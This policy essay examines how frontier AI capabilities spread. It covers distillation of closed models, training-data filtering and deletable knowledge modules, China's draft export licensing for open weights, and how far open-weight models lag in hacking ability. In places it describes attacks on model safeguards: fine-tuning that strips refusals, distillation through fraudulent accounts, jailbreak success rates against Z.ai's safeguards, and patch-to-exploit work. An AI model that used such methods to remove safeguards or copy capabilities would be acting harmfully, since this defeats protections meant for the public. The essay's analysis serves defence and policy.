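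A government could address both problems by setting minimum safeguards for every provider of a frontier model. It could test these safeguards by hiring people to pose as distillers and measuring how much they extract before they are stopped. Such a rule is compatible with Stout's argument about who can act most cheaply, since the providers would still do the policing.

Punishing the distillers is harder. Members of the House have introduced a model-theft bill, H.R. 8283, and a statute could settle whether it is illegal to covertly copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. But even when the conduct is already a crime, such as using stolen credit cards, prosecutors can't easily arrest a researcher in Beijing. The sanctions that Bessent threatened in July don't require an arrest, but they deter only a company that values its American business more than the data.

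Any penalty also needs a definition that excludes ordinary distillation. The industry letter of 24 July, published by Microsoft, defends the technique as a common way to improve and test models and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Amodei supports the letter's call for targeted rules against unlawful copying. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so a law against the technique would hurt American companies first.

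The difficult cases involve access without fraud. In April the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to it when it involves fraudulent accounts, proxy networks, evasion of access restrictions, or violations of a company's terms of service. Fraud is a good basis for a penalty, but a breach of terms of service is a bad one, because the provider writes the terms and could use them to forbid any customer from building a competing product. A start-up that pays for an account under its own name and trains a small model on the answers may be breaking a contract, but that is an ordinary dispute between companies.

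### Published models as teachers

None of these safeguards works when the teacher is an open-weight model. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Moonshot could run it on its own machines without an account, so OpenAI had no logs to search or requests to block.

An open-weight teacher also gives the student model more to learn from. Hosted services usually return only text, and the strongest ones now hide the full reasoning. Someone with the weights can read all of the reasoning and see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token. This extra information helps the student learn from fewer examples.

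Safeguards on closed models can restrict access only to abilities that no model with published weights has yet. An American laboratory gains little by withholding answers that K3 could give equally well.

### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals because the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never been trained on the hazardous text.

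They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. To decide what to leave out, they used two filters:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". An AI model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The program let a document through unless it contained at least two of the listed words, and about 92 percent of the documents passed.
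2. A small language model read the rest and estimated whether each one really contained hazardous knowledge or was, for example, an ordinary biology text.

The filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second step and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8 percent of the main dataset.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen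 steps.

That is a big improvement, but the attack was still modest. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three and a half hours on a single B200 chip. Collecting the text is more work, since 300 million tokens would fill roughly 2,500 books. That work might discourage a lone amateur, but a government laboratory could collect far more text and train for longer.

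The filtered models could also understand and use hazardous information that the researchers put into the prompt, as a search tool would. Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics and partly compensated for this weakness. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects better against people who don't know what to look for than against experts who already have the relevant papers.

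Filtering may also work less well for cyberattacks than for biology. A model can write good software without knowing how a virus spreads between mammals, but a model that is good at finding bugs will tend to find the ones an attacker could use. Distillation might also bring back some of what a careful filter kept out of a base model, if the developer then trains that model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says its research shows that copying from a frontier model can help a student model achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

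### Modules that a developer can delete

Anthropic points out that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to offer advanced virology to vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

In July 2026 the research company AE Studio and Anthropic published a way to get both versions from one training run. The method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer of the model for every hazardous subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the text, but training adjusts the module more often and sometimes freezes the general weights entirely, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module.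 The developer can later delete the module and leave the rest of the model intact.

The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the subject nearly as well as filtering had, and the removal held up about as well when they fine-tuned the model on hazardous text. With four modules, a developer can produce 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. The method also did better than filtering when half the data had no topic labels, which could matter a lot in practice because real datasets are usually badly labelled.

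The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the deleted subject. But they still performed better on that subject than smaller models did, so a very large model might remain dangerous after losing its module. K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

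Modular training could suit open-weight releases well, because a developer could publish the weights without the hazardous modules and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a hosted service. The developer would need to protect the modules from theft like any other unreleased weights, and their small size would make them faster to copy.

### Restricting the data itself

Filtering depends on each developer being willing to do it. A government could instead limit who gets the most hazardous data. Some biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting biological data into levels of risk, much as laboratories do with pathogens, and giving only vetted users access to the highest level. AI research already has a small example of restricted access, since scientists have to apply for access to the collection of hazardous biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their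 word list.

Such limits could matter most for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, an open model of DNA released in 2025. But those genomes remain in public databases, so anyone can download them and use them to fine-tune the model.

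Public data is as hard to recall as published weights, so restrictions would work best on unpublished results. Experiments that measure how particular mutations make a virus more contagious are expensive, few laboratories can do them, and governments pay for many of them. A funding agency could make controlled access a condition of the grant. This would make work harder for other scientists, who use the same results to design vaccines and watch for dangerous new strains.

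### Whether a government could verify compliance

Officials can't currently rely on public information to learn whether a developer filtered its training data. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big laboratories could filter their data, but "who knows if they do it". She said they keep pre-training secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

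An inspector inside the company could examine the dataset and rerun the filter on a sample. The developer might still add other data later, so the inspector would also need records of the whole training run. Testing the finished model would be simpler. Government testers could fine-tune it on hazardous text, as a determined attacker would, and measure how much text and computing it takes to make the model dangerous. This tests the result the government cares about, and a developer that uses a better method than filtering would pass too. The test should happen before publication, when a bad result can still change the decision.

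American testers might not be able to test a foreign model until its weights are published. They could then measure very accurately how dangerous the model was, but it would be too late to keep it from anyone.

A government can check whether American providers protect their models from distillation, but it can rarely prove what a Chinese developer did with the models' answers. A provider can tell from its logs that Moonshot received millions of answers, but not whether Moonshot trained on them. The January 2025 export framework would have required developers to count the compute used to generate any training data that came from other models, and BIS would have depended heavily on the developers' own records. A dishonest developer could rewrite copied answers, mix them with its own data or claim that they came from an open-weight model.

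### Why neither control works on published weights

Protecting Claude better won't change Moonshot's K3, whose weights already contain whatever it learned in training. Anthropic can close an account used to collect Claude's answers for training another model, but it can't remove what that model has already learned from them.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, doesn't work well either. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues compared one unlearning method with their modules. After fine-tuning on hazardous text, the unlearned model recovered nearly all the ability of a model trained on all the data, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

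A more reliable method would help developers remove hazardous material from models they haven't released. For K3, each person with a copy would have to apply it, and anyone planning to misuse the model would keep the original.

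## China's export rules and its future open models

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so American officials could review every American model before release and still have no control over most of the next generation of open weights. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Webster infers that Chinese officials considered the risk acceptable, because the government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

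On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published draft export rules that would require a company to get a licence to publish the weights of a leading model. The ministry plans to grant these licences automatically, but the requirement would give officials a formal opportunity to intervene.

### What counts as an export

The ministry keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies to the list. Of these, 23 are in AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power.

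The ministry's spokesperson explained the draft the same day in an interview, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The rules cover transfers of restricted technology from China to another country. Someone in Brazil who uses a Chinese model through an app receives answers but no technology, so the rules don't apply. The draft would affect a model on the restricted list as follows.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
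|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | Not an export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, automatic licence available |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Export, ordinary licence |
| First publication of the weights | Export, automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the rules |

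The ministry thus rejects the idea that access to a running model is an export, which was the basis for the American order that switched off Fable 5.

According to the table, Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install its closed model ERNIE 5.0 on the servers of one bank in Jakarta, but it could publish the same weights worldwide with an automatic licence. This makes more sense if officials mainly want to know who acquires Chinese technology and on what terms than if they mainly want to keep dangerous models from criminals.

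A recent case supports the second reading. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) connects the draft to Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus declared itself independent again.

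The case also shows how far Beijing's authority extends, since its officials undid a sale between an American buyer and a company based in Singapore. American threats, by contrast, didn't delay Moonshot's release. But the Chinese officials took about eight months, and they succeeded that late only because a sale can be reversed. If Manus had published a model's weights instead, an order in April would have come too late to recall them.

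### Which models the draft would restrict

According to 荣, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first figure is the same as in the American framework of January 2025. On the assumptions used earlier, K3's main training run reached about a fifth of that figure, but K3 would still be restricted because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 also exceed the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit but ranks in the top ten.

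The size test will probably cover fewer models as developers learn to do more with smaller ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, so it would be restricted only if it met one of the other conditions. The ranking compares models with one another and doesn't measure what they can do, so in two years the eleventh-best model may be far more dangerous than K3. If that model were small and trained with little compute, it could be published without a licence. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, which suits a policy of protecting a technical lead better than one of preventing misuse.

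The rules also depend on a model's training data. Exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" are restricted, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, could not be exported at all. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work among the other prohibited exports. Neither ban should affect an ordinary commercial model trained on text from the web.

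### What a company would do before publishing

If the final rules match the draft, Moonshot would have to apply for a licence to publish Kimi K4 once it finishes the model. The exemption for technology already in the public domain wouldn't apply, because K4 hasn't been published. The spokesperson described the automatic procedure as letting exports go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports them.

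For other restricted technology, Chinese regulations give officials 30 working days to review an application and another 15 to check the signed contract. That is about two months, much longer than the eleven days between K3's launch and the publication of its weights. With an automatic licence, officials would know that a release was coming but have little time to test the model. The spokesperson didn't say whether officials could refuse an automatic licence in an emergency.

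Officials might also be able to stop a release under the draft's rules on hacking technology. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A general-purpose model that programs well can do some of both. If officials decided that such a model fell under the prohibition, its developer couldn't legally publish it. The ministry says most items on the list have specific technical criteria, which should make it harder to read the prohibition that broadly. Still, a Chinese company with an exceptionally good hacking model would be wise to ask officials before uploading it.

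Part of the scheme is already in force. Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies on a government website, and they must continue until the final list takes effect. This applies to four kinds of transaction:

1. transferring ownership of a technology to someone abroad
2. licensing it for use abroad
3. a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control
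4. anything else the ministry specifies

China's Ministry of Commerce doesn't mention open releases here, but an open licence lets people abroad use the weights, so the second case arguably covers it. Companies seem to read it that way. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

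The registration form doesn't suit open-weight releases well. It has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price. A company that publishes weights can't name the recipients, who may be in any country, and it charges them nothing. Registering also isn't the same as getting permission, and in that respect the requirement resembles the American encryption rules of January 2000.

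### Openness and control in Chinese policy

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot opened K3 to users. Webster thinks some observers read too much into his call to "encourage open source and openness" when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights. The phrase comes from a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, and Xi went on to call for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014.

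Supporters of either policy can quote that speech, so the ministry's draft is better evidence. In early September, Sharma (2026) noted in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weight files of its laboratories' most advanced models. Six weeks later the ministry proposed a licence requirement but promised in the same document that open releases would get the licence automatically. Officials had evidently considered stopping such releases and decided against it for the time being. They could reverse that decision with little new drafting by removing open releases from the list of exports that qualify for automatic licences.

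The spokesperson also said that the new restrictions were meant to keep AI under human control. Xi had ended the July speech with a similar point, though Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that "control" in the speech means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue. A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not the developer planned to publish it, so officials who fear this might regulate training but not publication.

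### Reasons to keep publishing

Chinese developers publish weights partly because they are short of chips. As Webster explains, a company with limited hardware struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, foreign hosts can serve those users on their own machines. American chip controls therefore slow the training of Chinese models and give developers a reason to publish them. Open releases also attract investors and talented staff, which start-ups need more than established companies do.

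Releasing weights for free can also bring in money. Sharma describes Alibaba's Qwen as a way to win customers for the company's cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Moonshot's revenue from paid access to its models reportedly tripled after it released K3. The increase makes sense because few people can run K3 at home, so many who read about it and want to use it will pay Moonshot to run it for them.

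Open models can serve the Chinese government by creating demand for Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual number format and said the format was designed for the next generation of domestic chips. When DeepSeek released its main model of spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. So far this hasn't tied users to Chinese chips, because engineers need only days to move a Chinese model to American ones.

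Sharma compares the strategy with Huawei's and ZTE's sales of telecom equipment to poorer countries. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese credit for a network built by ZTE, and it later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to recover some bargaining power. Unlike a telephone network, weights are something the customer can keep and copy forever, but Sharma argues that countries still come to depend on the next release. A ministry that has built its services on Qwen can keep using this year's version, but it will fall behind if next year's isn't published.

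That would give Beijing a bargaining tool, and there is already a hint of one in the draft. The spokesperson promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body based in Shanghai. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* is about what ending open releases would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. But threatening to stop publishing would be less effective than Sharma suggests as long as customers can switch easily. Sharma accepts that a ministry able to retrain on an American model within three months isn't dependent yet. Using the threat once would also encourage every other customer to prepare to leave.

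### Reasons to stop

Webster considers it unlikely that fear of dissidents using open models to organise against the Communist Party would prompt a crackdown, though people outside China often suggest the models could be used this way. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens online has to pass several identity checks, and the platforms are heavily monitored. The best models also need expensive hardware, and developers train them to observe some political limits before publishing them.

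Cyberattacks on Chinese targets seem a likelier reason. K3 was weak at hacking, so it gave Beijing little cause for alarm in July, but by September Zhipu's newest open model could reportedly build complete exploits. If an attack like the one on South Korean banks hit Chinese banks, officials would find it hard to defend automatic licences. When explaining the draft, the spokesperson already mentioned "non-state actors" who might use such technology against critical infrastructure.

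China also has a competitive reason to restrict publication, which gets stronger as its models improve. A company in second place loses little by publishing its model, because its rivals already have something better. If a Chinese model became the best in the world, publishing it would give American companies and the Pentagon an advantage that they currently have to build for themselves. The top-ten condition suggests that the ministry has begun to think about this.

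### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement dealt with testing commercial models.

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, and the two governments then agreed to start talks on AI and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). China issued its draft about three weeks after the visit, and the United States tightened its chip rules in November. The spokesperson presented the draft as compatible with talks, saying that China wanted to work with other countries as equals on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

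Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, argued for mandatory tests that would have to be global to work. This is hard to dispute for open weights, since a dangerous model published in Hangzhou is available in Ohio within minutes. But neither the American nor the Chinese government currently requires the tests it would be asking the other to require. The American review is voluntary and reportedly leaves out American open-weight models, so the United States couldn't promise to test Meta's next release. China would have to replace its automatic licence with one that depends on test results.

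A narrow agreement between the United States and China looks more realistic than a general one. Both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used a published model to make a virus, and neither would gain much from it. Hacking would be harder to agree on because both governments do it themselves, and the National Security Agency won't share its classified hacking tests with Beijing. Biology may therefore be the best place to start, even though most of the alarm in 2026 was about cyberattacks.

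### What each side could verify

Foreign testers can already examine a hosted model before its weights are public. The American and British institutes published their results on K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. The American and Chinese governments could agree that developers will offer hosted access for a minimum period, say 30 days, before publishing weights. Anyone could verify compliance by comparing the two dates. Each side would also have to give the other's testers an account, which matters more to the Chinese, since Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

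Testing through a hosted service is limited because the developer's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and outsiders can't fine-tune it as an attacker would. Better testing requires the weights, which no laboratory would hand to a rival government. The developer could instead run an agreed set of tests on its own machines while foreign inspectors watched, but the inspectors would need to know that the developer hadn't substituted a weaker model.

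A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, would help with that. Changing even one weight produces a different string. The inspectors would record the hash during the test, and once the developer published the weights, anyone could compute the hash of the published file and check that it matched. They could also repeat the tests and expose a false result. By then nobody could recall the model, but a government caught cheating would find it hard to get another agreement. Outsiders can't check a hosted model this way because they don't have its weights, so promises about open models are easier to verify in this respect.

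None of this helps with the secret military model that Amodei fears most, since it would never come up for release. To find it, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of China's advanced chips, including those in military data centres. China and the United States would each have to let the other inspect its chips this way, while American export rules treat China's access to such chips as a threat.

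## How much time a control on new models buys

On 12 June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5. On 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked three simulated computer networks about as well as Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level.

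An order to one developer leaves the others free to continue. They know the capability is achievable, they can read much of the research behind it, and achieving the same result costs them less each year. A control on a new model therefore provides time until one of them publishes an equivalent, and its value depends on how long that takes and what people do in the meantime.

### Three months or seven

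The usual measure is the lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and the publication of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, so it was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it. By 3 December, 29 days later, the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind.

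The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index that the research group Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

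AISI's own tests gave a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why the July figure is a range. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The test can't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going.

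Averages over several releases are similar. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the general lag at three months, and it later found an average of four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This figure is a poor guide to how soon the next open-weight model will catch up, because it includes Chinese models with unpublished weights and covers a period when Chinese developers were much further behind.

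All these figures measure time from a closed model's release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models may be further behind the best models in existence than behind the best ones on sale.

### What the benchmarks miss

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

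Open-weight models also did worse at ordinary work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, with about the same instructions a new employee would get. Closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with that.

On the other hand, an attacker doesn't need a model that can do a researcher's job. A model that can already write working exploits is useful to an attacker even if it's weak at designing experiments. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it didn't try special methods to get the best out of them.

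The time a control buys also depends on the model's size. A government can still reach many users of a model as large as K3 through the hosts that run it, but this protection lasts only slightly longer than the ordinary lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. After that, there may be no host for a government to order.

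### A slower release cycle

A control can make open developers publish later without making them stop. The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an open model is three months behind when its developer publishes it, and the successor comes six months later, again three months behind. Until the successor appears, the lag grows by a day every day, so it rises from three months to nine and then drops back to three. The average is:

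(3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6 months.

If the interval between releases doubles to twelve months, the lag rises from three months to fifteen, and the average is:

(3 + 15) ÷ 2 = 9 months.

Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, although each new model arrives six months later than it would have. If Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power, the expected change is about this large.

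The example assumes that the delayed model is better than the one the developer would have released on time, so it is still only three months behind at release. If the developer instead used the extra six months to finish the same model on fewer chips, that model would be nine months behind at release, and the control would have gained much more time.

It also assumes that nobody else publishes. If two developers each take twelve months between models, but one publishes in January and the other in July, the public gets a new best open model every six months, and the average lag is back to six months. So a control that slows Moonshot also has to slow Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

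American companies also publish weights. On 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If no Chinese model had been available that day, and everything else had been the same, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Even a completely successful policy against Chinese open models would have gained only 84 days by this measure. The gain would have been larger a week earlier, because Amazon published Ergo's weights only on 1 December.

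### Why catching up gets cheaper

Developers who come later need less compute for the same result, because researchers keep finding better training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes:

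8 × log₂(10) = 8 × 3.32 = about 27 months.

A training run that needs 11,600 chips today would then need about 1,160. The estimate is based on historical data and is uncertain. Its range is roughly five to fourteen months for each halving, so the tenfold fall could take between 17 and 47 months.

Models from 2025 and 2026 show that one developer can match another much faster than this. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after training it with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's data on the general lag. Three months later, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored the same with 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. If the compute needed halved every eight months, an eightfold fall would have taken two years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months on less than a tenth of the compute, though Epoch AI marks its compute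 figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

Such pairs do not establish a new rate of progress, because developers differ greatly in how efficiently they train at any one time. In the same data, xAI used over seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, and Grok 4 scored lower. A follower can also learn from published research, or copy through distillation, without finding a better method itself. DeepSeek's own models give a cleaner comparison. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose from 142 to 146 with only 5 percent more compute.

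A Chinese company will therefore be able to train a better model in 2028 than it can now with the roughly 330 B200 chips that the November 2026 rule lets it rent in one foreign data centre.

### Cheap training also helps the leaders

Falling costs don't necessarily let followers overtake the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. Under the access effect, more people can afford to reach a given capability. Under the performance effect, everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend the most.

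Suppose a leader can train a model with 10²⁷ operations and a follower can use only 10²⁶. After 27 months of progress at the rate above, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's first one. By then the leader can use the same 10²⁷ operations to train a model that would have taken 10²⁸ at the start, so the follower is still 27 months behind.

The actual lag is much shorter than 27 months, partly because followers don't keep their budgets fixed. If the follower in this example doubled its compute every six months, it would reach the leader's old capability in about 11 months. Chip controls can stop a follower from combining better methods with a rapidly growing supply of chips, but they do nothing about the better methods themselves.

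Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and their governments a chance to warn others and prepare. This lead helps less if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone design a dangerous virus can still do so after the leading developer builds a better one. The lead then helps only if the better model can defend against the older one.

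### Patching before the open models arrive

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should plan for capabilities to spread, because trying to stop the spread forever would take increasingly intrusive controls as training gets cheaper. Toner calls the period before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to become more resilient.

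The best test so far of how much time a control buys began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made a similar ability available to everyone about five months later. Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026), so even the low end of his estimate was slightly too long.

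Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which chose the limited release and competes with Z.ai. But Epoch AI's index supports their main point, since GLM-5.3 scored only five points below Mythos Preview. In Fasano and colleagues' own tests, simple techniques got past Z.ai's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, which suggests that the safeguards will add little to the buffer.

A discovered flaw remains exploitable until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned them into working exploits that needed a single click from the victim, at a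 cost of roughly $1,000 each. A head start of five months is worth much less to people whose software updates arrive late. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would be a good use of such a head start.

By October the repair work was under strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an onslaught of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and reports that emergency responders were struggling to keep up. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to patch the internet. That is reasonable, since defenders can fix a flaw once it is disclosed. But the strain also suggests that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair.

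### Testing, and the slower work in biology

Testers can use the lag to forecast when other models might reach the same abilities. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It could then warn organisations that models without the same safeguards might follow within months, long before it had such a model to test. These forecasts work only if testers get early access to the closed models and the next lag is similar to the last one.

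The same few months are less useful in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which are useful for both medicine and weapons. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but open-weight models trail closed ones by less than eleven months on almost every measure.

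A government can't start developing a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made, so it would do better to use the time on defences that work against many threats, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for unusual viruses and stockpiling masks. Some of these could be in use within months if the funding and rules were already in place. Where preparation takes years, the time gained from one model's lag is too short, and the work has to begin before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

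### When delay helps the wrong people

Restricting a model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from most defenders. Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software did not. Cost matters to such users, and AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. A defender can use a cheap model to check a network repeatedly and can keep the results private, and Hugging Face's break-in shows that defenders need this.

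Costs fall equally for attackers, though, and they need to find only one flaw. Whether a delay helps defenders overall depends on how many of them have the restricted model and whether they protect software that others use. A fix in a widely used program also protects a small hospital that doesn't have the model, provided the hospital installs it.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely that open-weight models had closed the gap, so restricting models such as Mythos no longer made much difference. At the time, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", and Mythos Preview's users were finding flaws that attackers with GLM-5.2 might have missed. Uren's argument was much stronger by November, when K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's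 tests.

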